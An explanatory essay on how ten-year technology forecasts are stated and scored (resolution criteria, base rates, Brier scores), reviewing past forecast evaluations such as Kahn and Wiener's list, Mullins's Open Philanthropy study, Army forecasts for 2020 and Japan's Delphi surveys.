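# Forecasting scientific and technological breakthroughs ten years ahead

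## What a ten-year forecast claims and how it is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which inventions will arrive, when, how well they will work and how quickly people will adopt them. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War. The US National Academies, in *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, trace it to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. Forecasters have since consulted panels of experts, extrapolated from past data and searched history for analogies. It is hard to say whether any of these methods works ten years ahead, partly because so many forecasters left out the details needed to check their forecasts.

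A recent and widely read example is *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman writes that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, then suggests two possibilities. The world might go from "solving high-energy physics" (the study of the smallest constituents of matter and the forces between them) one year to beginning space colonization the next. Or it might go from a major breakthrough in materials science one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces", which carry large amounts of information between a brain and a machine, the next.

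Altman gives no probabilities, and the "maybe" applies to the whole sentence. He seems to be illustrating how fast one advance might follow another, without committing himself to any of the four. He is a little firmer about nearer dates. He writes that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that even these claims depend heavily on the "may" and on what counts as a novel insight or a real-world task.

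The four ideas would be hard to mark right or wrong when the time comes because their terms and deadline are vague. "Solving" high-energy physics might mean a theory that unites gravity with the other forces, an experiment that confirms such a theory, or only a consensus among physicists that the main puzzles have been resolved. Space colonization might begin with a cargo landing, a crew that stays for a year, or a settlement that can feed itself. Someone announces a major materials breakthrough in most years, so whether one had occurred would depend on how strict the judge was. "High-bandwidth" has no figure attached, and "by 2035" could mean by the first day of that year or the last.

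### Four stages, and how far apart they lie

The wording also doesn't specify which event Altman means. A forecaster might be predicting the date of any of four stages in a technology's development: the discovery of a principle, a working demonstration, a product on sale, or wide use. Solving high-energy physics could only be a discovery. A brain-computer interface sounds more like a product, because Altman says at least some people will probably decide to "plug in".

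The gaps between stages in the solar cell's development ranged from one year to more than a century. The US Department of Energy, in its timeline of solar technology, dates the discovery to 1839, when the French scientist Edmond Becquerel noticed that an electrolytic cell generated more electricity in the light. A useful demonstration came 115 years later, in 1954, when Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson at Bell Labs made a silicon cell that could run everyday equipment. Charles Fritts had described selenium cells in 1883, but they produced too little power to do that, so even "working" needs a definition. Western Electric began selling licences a year after the Bell Labs demonstration, in 1955, and early successful products included solar-powered dollar-bill changers.

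Solar cells took much longer to come into wide use. In a study of 13 technologies, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) dated the first commercial solar units on the German grid to 1991 and widespread use in Germany to 2009. Worldwide, solar generation rose from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). The 2025 figure is just under 9% of all electricity. A forecaster in 1954 who expected solar cells to reach the market within ten years would have been right with nine years to spare, but one who expected wide use within ten years would have missed by about 45 years.

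Vague pessimistic forecasts are as hard to score as vague optimistic ones. In June 1954, *Scientific American* judged that Bell's solar cell was "not likely to replace large-scale power plants". George Musser, who later reprinted the story in *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell*, finds the predictions "charmingly dated", but it is hard to show that this one was wrong because it gives no date, quantity or probability. It held up for decades, and whether it still holds depends on what "replace" means.

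The same story contains a better forecast. Bell's scientists thought straightforward engineering could raise the cell's efficiency, the share of sunlight it turned into electricity, from 6% to 10%. That number can be checked, and the Department of Energy lists commercially available 10% cells in 1959. But the forecast had no deadline, so it could have stayed open indefinitely without being counted wrong.

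### Horizon, resolution criteria and base rate

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. Altman's passage appeared in June 2025, so its horizon is about ten and a half years if "by 2035" means the end of the year. The *resolution criteria* are the written test that decides whether the forecast came true. In a test for wide use, the first difficulty is choosing a threshold. Gross and colleagues found that earlier researchers had set the threshold anywhere between 1% and 50% of a market. They chose the year in which a technology first reached 20% of its own peak, and for technologies that were still growing they used the latest available figure as the peak. German solar power passed that test in 2009 on the data they had. A higher peak would push the date later, so a forecaster who borrowed this definition would have to fix the peak in advance, or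 the verdict could later change.

The same 13 histories also provide rough *base rates*. A base rate is how often an event happened in a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. By the dates Gross and colleagues give, four of the 13 technologies went from laboratory prototype to market within ten years: cash cards, LCD televisions, compact fluorescent bulbs and LED lights. None reached wide use in under 20 years. A forecaster who knew nothing else about a new prototype might therefore start near 30% for "on sale within ten years" and near zero for "in wide use within ten years". The 30% is surely too high for inventions in general, because Gross and colleagues deliberately left out technologies that failed.

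### Why the probability matters

A horizon and a test determine whether an event happened in time, but judging how good the forecaster was also requires a stated probability. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, in a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

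A forecast without a probability can't be checked for calibration, because there is no number to compare with how often such predictions come true. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, lists missing probabilities among several obstacles to learning from old forecasts. In his example, someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they held each with 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they held each with 90%. If the forecaster wrote only "maybe", a reader can't tell which level of confidence was meant.

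Translating words like "maybe" and "likely" into numbers can mislead, because people read them very differently. Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on phrases of this kind, and their answers varied widely. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several earlier studies in a table that puts "maybe" at about 45% and "likely" at about 66%, but these are averages and hide that variation. Applying the 45% to Altman would also attribute to him a nearly even chance of solving high-energy physics within the decade, an estimate he never gave.

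Accuracy matters even if the purpose of a forecast is to improve decisions. The National Academies argue that accuracy is desirable but not strictly necessary, and that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. A vivid picture of 2035 may well prompt useful preparation. But a health regulator who thinks brain-computer interfaces have a 2% chance of reaching the market in ten years should prepare differently from one who thinks the chance is 40%, and a forecast of "maybe" does not help the regulator choose between these estimates. The National Academies also concede that nobody can know whether a decision was good without hindsight, so forecasts still need to be scored.

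### The Brier score

The usual way of keeping score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried that forecasters would "play the system", that is, say whatever earned the best marks instead of what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a measure that removes the temptation. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2, twice the modern ones.)

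Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten events, and seven happen. Each of the seven contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the other three contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.25. A forecaster who said 70% every time would get 0.09 for each of the seven and 0.49 for each of the three, for a total of 2.10 and a better score of 0.21. A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25, the same as the one who said 90%.

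By the same arithmetic, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%. Saying 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30, because squaring the error makes one confident miss add more to the score than several confident hits take off.

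*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a standard way to split a score into parts, in which the score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the score of someone who knows only the base rate and always forecasts it. If seven of the ten events happen, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every forecaster. The table applies the method to the ten events and adds a forecaster who can partly distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

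| Forecast for ten events, of which seven happen | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 90% for six (all happen), 20% for four (one happens) | 0.210 | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.082 |

Calibration alone can lower a forecaster's score to 0.21. A lower score requires some knowledge of which events will happen. In Brier's own example, which uses real forecasts, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecaster scored about 0.095.

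These measures need many outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, that one case cannot show whether the forecaster was overconfident or unlucky. If Altman had put a probability on each of his four ideas, there would be only four outcomes to score after ten years. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2016) draws on thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events over three years, which was enough to establish that confidence roughly matched accuracy.

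### Easy questions

The uncertainty term depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so a forecaster can get a good score without skill. Suppose Anna picks events that nearly always happen, gives each one 95%, and sees 95% of them occur. Her score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Ben takes questions whose outcomes split evenly. He gives half of them 80% and the other half 20%, and the events occur at exactly those rates. His score is 0.16, more than three times as bad as Anna's. Yet anyone who knew the base rate could have matched Anna, whereas forecasting the base rate on Ben's questions would have scored 0.25. Good calibration alone is even easier to achieve without skill. As Muehlhauser notes, a person who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin will look superbly calibrated.

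The easy answer to a question about whether a breakthrough will happen within ten years is usually no. Someone who gives 2% to each of fifty extravagant claims, one of which comes true, gets a Brier score of about 0.02 without knowing which one it would be. A sceptic's excellent score on such a list is therefore weak evidence of foresight, and an enthusiast who scores poorly on a harder list may still have some. The fairest remedy is to have everyone answer the same questions, which is why Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, call such tournaments "level-playing-field competitions". If nobody else has answered the same questions, the next best comparison is with a forecaster who always states the base rate, provided that someone chose the reference class before the results came in.

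## What reviews of past technology forecasts found

Several researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts came true. The share that did ranged from 14% to 76% across their reviews, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they judged the forecasts. The forecasters seldom stated probabilities, so the researchers could not calculate Brier scores and reported these shares, called hit rates, instead.

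### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the main texts of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" before the century ended. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate these forecasts on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the scale, which ran from 1 ("Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet") and 4 ("Oops") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts were counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

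Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or less in each of the other eight groups, which included materials, aerospace, defense and health. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. They ranked human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation near the bottom.

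Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later marked the same 100 forecasts alone and found that 49% had clearly occurred, so the strict total barely changed with a different marker. But Hines thought another 25% had come close, and counting those would raise the total to 74%. Forecasters who mark their own work have also reported high figures. Hines mentions about 67% for a set of forecasts by Hines and colleagues, and a claim of 78% by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

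Kahn and Wiener's list is unusually informative because they came close to stating a probability. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. A second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports that reading. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means a probability between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought the first 100 were more than 83% likely.

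If Kahn and Wiener gave each of the hundred forecasts a 92.5% probability and 45 came true, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The overconfidence is hard to dismiss, even though "great likelihood" may have meant something like 65–90% and they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Counting all of Hines's near misses as correct still leaves the total well short of 90%.

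### Marking the date

Kahn and Wiener gave one deadline for everything. A forecaster who names a year for each event makes a stronger claim. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested such forecasts, counting each as a success if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The underlying project checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Kott and Perconti's summary of the result, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), gives success rates of about 38–39% for horizons up to ten years and only 14% for longer ones. It is unclear which figure suits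 a forecast like Altman's, which looks slightly more than ten years ahead.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined forecasts made for ten or more years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess and could check 435 of them. She applied the same 30% margin unless the forecaster had given a range of dates, in which case the event had to fall within that range.

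Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded, and the rate for technology forecasts alone was 37%. The success rate varied little with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The allowed margin of error grew with the horizon, so these rates don't show that forecasting thirty years ahead is as easy as forecasting ten. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within a window of seven calendar years, while a thirty-year forecast had a window of nineteen. Errors that grew roughly in proportion to the horizon would produce a steady success rate like this one.

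Fye and colleagues found that 14% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, while Mullins found 37%. This gap is harder to explain, but the choice of documents probably matters a good deal. Two NASA reports from the 1970s supplied 65 of the forecasts that Mullins checked, and 34 of those succeeded. If all 65 were classed as technology forecasts, only 13 of the other 63 technology forecasts succeeded, about 21%. Open Philanthropy had also chosen Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, so even 21% may overstate the success of long-range forecasting in general.

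The two reviews' results are much closer at ten years, the horizon that matters most here. Roughly a third to two-fifths of dated forecasts came true within three years of the predicted date. This base rate is usable but rough, because Mullins had only 47 forecasts at exactly ten years. It applies to specific forecasts, published by organisations, that something would happen in a given year. Looser claims might come true more or less often.

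### Do trends beat experts?

Both reviews found that forecasts based on numerical data did better than those based on opinion. In Mullins's sample, 48% of the forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded, against 16% of those that came from asking experts. The difference is statistically very strong, but the percentages come from few documents. Only three used quantitative trends, and one of these, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, provided 19 of the method's 38 successes. Without it, the method's success rate drops to about 37%, level with that of computer models.

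The expert figure depends almost entirely on a 1964 RAND Corporation report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who used an early Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions again after seeing the group's earlier answers. About one in six of the report's forecasts succeeded. One of the odder forecasts was that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type weapon that a soldier could carry. The bazooka had entered service in 1942, so Mullins counted the forecast as a failure with an error of 42 years, while suspecting that the researchers had misunderstood what the experts meant. Comparing this report with three trend studies on other subjects can't show how the same experts would have done with NASA's questions.

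Across two samples of past forecasts, experts were not consistently better than quantitative methods at predicting whether something would happen. Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened. They inferred that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. But after Mullins excluded twelve extreme errors, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts concerned events that had happened, compared with 52 of 78 from quantitative trends. The advantage of quantitative trends in predicting when events will happen has better support, and it makes sense for quantities that change steadily.

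It is also unsafe to accept the two reviews' shared finding that forecasters are as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins could measure the error in years only for events that had happened, which left out 187 of 423 forecasts. A machine predicted for 1990 that still did not exist in 2018 was at least 28 years late, yet it contributed nothing to the average. Some of the 187 were claims about a level in a particular year, such as a population, and lateness means little for those. But leaving out the machines that had not been built makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

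### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a far more favorable result. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and Ralph Peters's adventure novel *The War in 2020*. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts. They could skip any outside their expertise, but at least four scientists assessed each forecast. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the best-informed judges and to clear published evidence.

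The judges asked whether anyone in a technologically developed country had brought the technology to technology readiness level 8. On this nine-step scale, level 8 means that engineers have built the actual system and qualified it through tests, while level 9 requires proof in real missions. A product on sale or in experimental use also counted. The judges did not require military adoption, because armies may not adopt a technology until there is a war. They could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true.

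The average score was 0.76. On two looser measures, 81% of the forecasts earned at least half credit, and 89% concerned areas where research had advanced and was continuing. The last figure means little because, by that standard, a forecast of fusion power would stay correct as long as governments kept funding fusion research. However, Kott and Perconti published two years before the deadline, so a few of the forecasts counted as failures may have come true in time.

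As in Albright's review, forecasts about information technology did much better than the rest. The 38 forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that hit targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

### One forecast under three rules

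The same forecast can be scored as too early or too late, depending only on the rule for what counts as fulfilling it. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 1990 someone predicts that a robot that picks and packs strawberries will be on sale in 2010. A robot that only picks goes on sale in 2003, and one that does both goes on sale in 2017.

The 30% rule allows a 20-year forecast a margin of six years, so the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016. The complete robot arrived a year too late, so the forecast counts as wrong. It would still count as wrong if a lenient checker accepted the picking robot, which arrived a year too early.

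At the end of 2010, eight judges rate the forecast. Two say "Bingo", four say "Okay", and two say "Not Yet" because the robot cannot pack. Their ratings average exactly 2, so the forecast counts as accurate. If one of the four judges who said "Okay" had said "Not Yet" instead, the average would have been 2.125 and the forecast would have failed.

By the readiness rule, a robot with one of the two promised functions was on sale before the deadline. Half credit seems fair.

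| Review | Test | Overall result | The strawberry robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Eight judges' average rating is 2 or lower | About 45% | 1 |
| Fye and colleagues | Event within 30% of the horizon on either side | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | 0 |
| Mullins | The same, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% | 0 |
| Kott and Perconti | Ready, on sale or in use by the deadline, with partial credit | 0.76 | 0.5 |

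The reviewers also treated hedges in opposite ways. Mullins excluded statements containing "maybe", "may" or "could" as too uncertain to be forecasts, but treated "likely" as a plain prediction. Kott and Perconti deleted the qualifiers, so a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research became a statement that it would be available. Mullins would have excluded Altman's sentence about high-energy physics and brain-computer interfaces because it contains "maybe". Kott and Perconti would have turned it into several firm predictions that Altman did not make.

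So 0.76 and 14% do not measure the same thing. An event that comes twenty years early can satisfy the readiness rule, and the Army judges were not looking for mass use. The forecasts also differed in difficulty, and "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" was a safe one to make in the 1990s.

### How much the reviews can teach

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, was disappointed by it, and gave seven reasons in a 2019 essay on long-range forecasting why it is hard to learn much from such exercises. One is the missing probabilities, and another is vague wording. RAND's experts, for example, predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. Kahn and Wiener gave a figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over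 in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

Nobody seems to have planned to check most of these forecasts, so the forecasters also had little reason to put accuracy ahead of, say, an interesting story. And since nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, apparent differences between methods may be differences between subjects or authors, as the NASA and RAND reports illustrate. Muehlhauser also doubts how well old exercises represent present-day forecasting by people who know the research on calibration and start from base rates. The record may therefore understate how well careful forecasters do today, but nobody has yet shown that they do better when forecasting ten years ahead.

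The remaining objection is that nobody knows how hard the old forecasts were. Muehlhauser suggests comparing them with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same period, or with a simple extrapolation of past data. No such comparison exists for most old forecasts. Fye et al. and Mullins compared forecasts with random guessing instead, and Muehlhauser finds neither comparison convincing.

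Mullins's calculation assumes that the guesser picks a horizon between 1 and 36 years at random and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, so its chance of success is 7 in 59, or 12%. A thirty-year forecast has a 19-year window and a 32% chance. The average over all 36 horizons is 21%, but this is too low because the study contained no horizons under ten years. Without them, the average rises to 25%. The calculation also assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, which makes the estimate too high. Many of the real events had not happened at all, and a guesser would do worse on events that may never happen. It is therefore hard to say what the proper baseline would be.

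Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method beat guessing. The statistical test could not show this, because it checked only whether a method did significantly *worse* than guessing. Expert opinion scored 17% after extreme errors were removed, below the 21% for guessing, but passed because the shortfall could have been due to chance. In an appendix with slightly different counts (9 successes out of 61), expert opinion did significantly worse than guessing. Trend forecasts, at 48%, are the only large group that looks comfortably better than guessing, and half of their successes came from one report.

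Kott and Perconti point out that none of these reviewers checked whether the technologies that did arrive had been forecast. They checked only whether forecast technologies arrived, and scoring the forecasts better would not fill that gap. A panel could have a perfect hit rate and still miss the most important invention of its time. For an army, they note, such a miss is as serious as a false alarm.

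### Why information technology was easier to forecast

Reviews that used different rules for judging forecasts, and covered different periods and subjects, have found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Albright found this in civilian forecasts from 1967, and Kott and Perconti found it in military forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but said their data could not explain why.

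The difference in accuracy between information and physical forecasts is unlikely to be due to chance. In the military sample, 36 of 38 information forecasts earned at least half credit, compared with 30 of 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti calculate that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 200 times. With a stricter cut-off, which excludes forecasts that earned exactly half credit, the figure is about once in 30. Their calculation treats the forecasts as independent, which they were not, since many concerned drones or networks. The true probabilities are therefore higher, but two other reviews found a difference in the same direction, which compensates for the weaker statistical evidence.

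Some of the gap comes from contradictory forecasts in the list. The weapons category includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would operate on aerial gunships and another that no ground or air platform would have them. Two forecasts about laser weapons conflict in the same way. At most one forecast in each pair could be right. But even if all four scored zero, removing them would raise the physical average only from 0.65 to about 0.72, still well below 0.87.

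Easier wording may account for more. The information forecasts include "Multispectral sensors will be available", which gives no performance figure. One physical forecast describes a crewed combat vehicle that an aircraft could lift and carry at up to 200 kilometres an hour for more than 1,500 kilometres. Each added requirement gives a forecast another way to fail. Neither Albright nor Kott and Perconti asked anyone to rate how hard the forecasts were, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap would remain if the forecasts were equally demanding.

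Slow adoption may explain part of the gap, since new vehicles and materials need factories, safety approvals and buyers with a lot of money. It can't explain all of it, because the gap also appeared under Kott and Perconti's rule, which did not require adoption. The time and money needed to reach level 8 may also matter, since building and testing a full-size vehicle is slower and more expensive than testing software.

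Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were following sustained trends. By 1967 their capability was already rising and their cost falling, and the lower cost let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. If this is right, predictability depends on whether a technology has a long measured trend, and some physical technologies should be predictable too. NASA's *Outlook for Space* is consistent with this, since 19 of its 28 forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, although that total does not separate electronics from rockets. None of these reviewers tested the explanation directly, which would require sorting old forecasts by whether a trend was visible at the time and then comparing information and physical technologies within each group.

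The trend explanation seems the best of these, partly because it also accounts for the worst failures on Kahn and Wiener's list. Engineers could make worldwide communication cheap by improving technology that already worked, but human hibernation required a discovery that no one could date from a cost curve. The explanation doesn't cover every case, since using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation was one of the four worst-rated forecasts of the hundred, even though the explosives already existed in 1967.

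## Expert panels and Japan's surveys since 1971

When a technology has no measured trend to extend, forecasters usually ask the people who work on it. A *Delphi survey* does this by questionnaire, so that no senior or stubborn expert can sway a meeting. In their 1964 study for RAND, Gordon and Helmer gave a series of questionnaires to experts in six areas, including automation, space and scientific breakthroughs. About one in six of the experts' forecasts succeeded. Japan's government adopted the method soon afterwards and has run a survey about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which belongs to the science ministry, took over with the fifth survey. No other country has kept up such a series without a break, according to Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011).

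### How a Delphi survey works

The organisers first draw up a list of topics, which are short statements of possible achievements, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". For the eleventh survey, in 2019, seven specialist panels with 74 members settled on 702 topics, according to slides from the science ministry, MEXT. They worked from the previous survey's topics, 233 reported signs of change and a map of 895 research areas.

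In February and March 2019, NISTEP asked 6,697 respondents to rate each topic's importance and estimate when someone, anywhere in the world, would achieve it. In May and June, NISTEP showed them the first-round results and asked the questions again, and 5,352 replied. The forecast in such a survey is normally the median year, which has as many answers before it as after it. The organisers also report the range of the middle half of the answers.

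Suppose seven experts predict that a new kind of battery will arrive in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060. The median is 2035, and the middle half of the answers runs from 2030 to 2045. After seeing these results, the experts answer again with 2030, 2033, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2042 and 2060. The median is now 2037, and the middle half spans nine years instead of fifteen.

That span measures how much the experts disagree, not how uncertain they are about the battery. If all seven had answered 2037, the span would be zero, even if each privately gave that date little more than a 50% chance. A Delphi survey that collects only years therefore provides no probabilities to score for calibration.

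The median can also leave out people who think a topic will never be realized. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) explains that respondents to the tenth survey could answer that a topic was already realized, would be realized, would not be realized, or that they didn't know. Only those who answered "would be realized" gave a year. If two more battery experts had answered "would not be realized" and the organisers had counted those answers as later than any date, the second-round median would have been 2040 instead of 2037.

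In the tenth survey, on average, about six in ten of those who answered a topic rated their own expertise in it as low, and only one or two in ten rated it as high. But the organisers had invited people to choose narrow subfields, and Yokoo and Koshiba think the answers were better informed than in earlier surveys, when one person might answer half the topics in a whole field.

Some organisers now drop the separate rounds. The Millennium Project, an international futures group, is running a "real-time" Delphi on the social effects of artificial general intelligence by 2035. Participants can log back in to see the group's evolving views and revise their own. *Deadline extended* (Di Berardo, 2026) gives the closing date as 31 December 2026.

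### What the second round changes

Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of the tenth survey, which NISTEP held a month apart in the autumn of 2014. The survey covered 932 topics and asked when each would be technically realized somewhere in the world and when it would be used in society, chiefly in Japan. These dates changed more between rounds than any other answers. In about a fifth of topics, the median date moved later, typically by two or three years. In about half, the range of answers narrowed, usually to around five years. Ratings of importance hardly changed.

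People who answered both rounds kept 85% of their dates for technical realization and 82% of those for use in society. Most changes brought an answer closer to the most common one. Some people who had expected success by 2020 moved their dates later, and some who had expected it after 2030 moved theirs earlier, often by five or ten years.

The respondents had learned what their colleagues thought, but probably little new about the technologies, since only a month had passed. Their agreement may still have improved the forecasts if the people with the weakest reasons were the ones who changed their answers. Yokoo and Koshiba had no outcomes to test this against, so the narrower span should not be taken as evidence of accuracy.

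Part of the difference between the rounds came from people dropping out. Only 1,933 of the 4,309 first-round respondents returned, whereas earlier surveys had kept more than 80%. Those who left had answered differently in the first round from those who stayed, and overall this gap was larger than the gap between the two rounds. Feedback also had some effect, because dates still moved in 20–30% of topics when Yokoo and Koshiba looked only at people who had answered both rounds.

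Convergence can also hide a good minority opinion. In a survey a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents hinted at early success, but a median could not reflect their views. NISTEP wanted to keep such views visible, so it based its main analysis of the tenth survey on the first round.

The median years are less precise than they look. In the first round, the median date for technical realization was exactly 2020 for 245 topics and exactly 2025 for another 362, together 65% of the topics that received a date. Experts were evidently answering in round numbers, so a shift of two years in a median may mean little. The eleventh survey offered five-year bands instead.

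### Seventy percent, mostly in part

For the ninth survey, twelve expert panels classified the topics from the first five surveys as "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized" as of the end of 2009. Yokoo reports that about 70% had been at least partially realized. The share fully realized rose with the age of the survey, but the unrealized 30% did not shrink, which suggests that those topics either were extremely hard or had stopped mattering.

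The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* compares the surveys using assessments made about twenty years after each one. The table shows the study's percentages beside Yokoo's topic counts.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
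| Third (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighted by the number of topics, about 18% had come fully true after twenty years and another 53% partly true. With half credit for the partial cases, as in Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts, the score would be about 0.44, compared with 0.76 for the Army's forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair to the Japanese experts because their surveys looked thirty years ahead, so some of the unrealized topics were not yet due.

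The fall in full realization from 28% to 10% looks like a decline in skill, and changes in the questions can explain only a small part of it. The institute points out that from the third survey onwards more topics concerned scientific explanation or wide use. Assessors often rated wide use as partly realized because it is hard to say when it has arrived. Topics of these two kinds grew from 20% of the first survey to 33% of the fifth. Even if none of them could ever count as fully realized, that growth would have lowered the first survey's 28% only to about 23%.

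A better explanation is that topics in the later surveys were further off. Based on the dates the experts gave, the institute classed 24% of topics in the first survey as short-term, but fewer than 2% in the fifth. Yokoo found that topics with early expected dates generally came true more often, so a list with almost none of them would score worse even if the experts were just as good.

The institute carried out a second review for NISTEP, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the earlier assessors had judged unrealized. The reviewers first searched press releases and news reports. They sent unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and experienced panellists then made the final judgments. About 70% of the topics had been realized,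 again counting those partly realized.

In that review, "partially realized" could mean that some of several listed items had arrived, that a poorly defined topic had been realized to some extent, or that part of a single aim had been met. The same label may therefore cover both a half success, where one of two useful things had arrived, and a topic too vague for anyone to show that it had failed.

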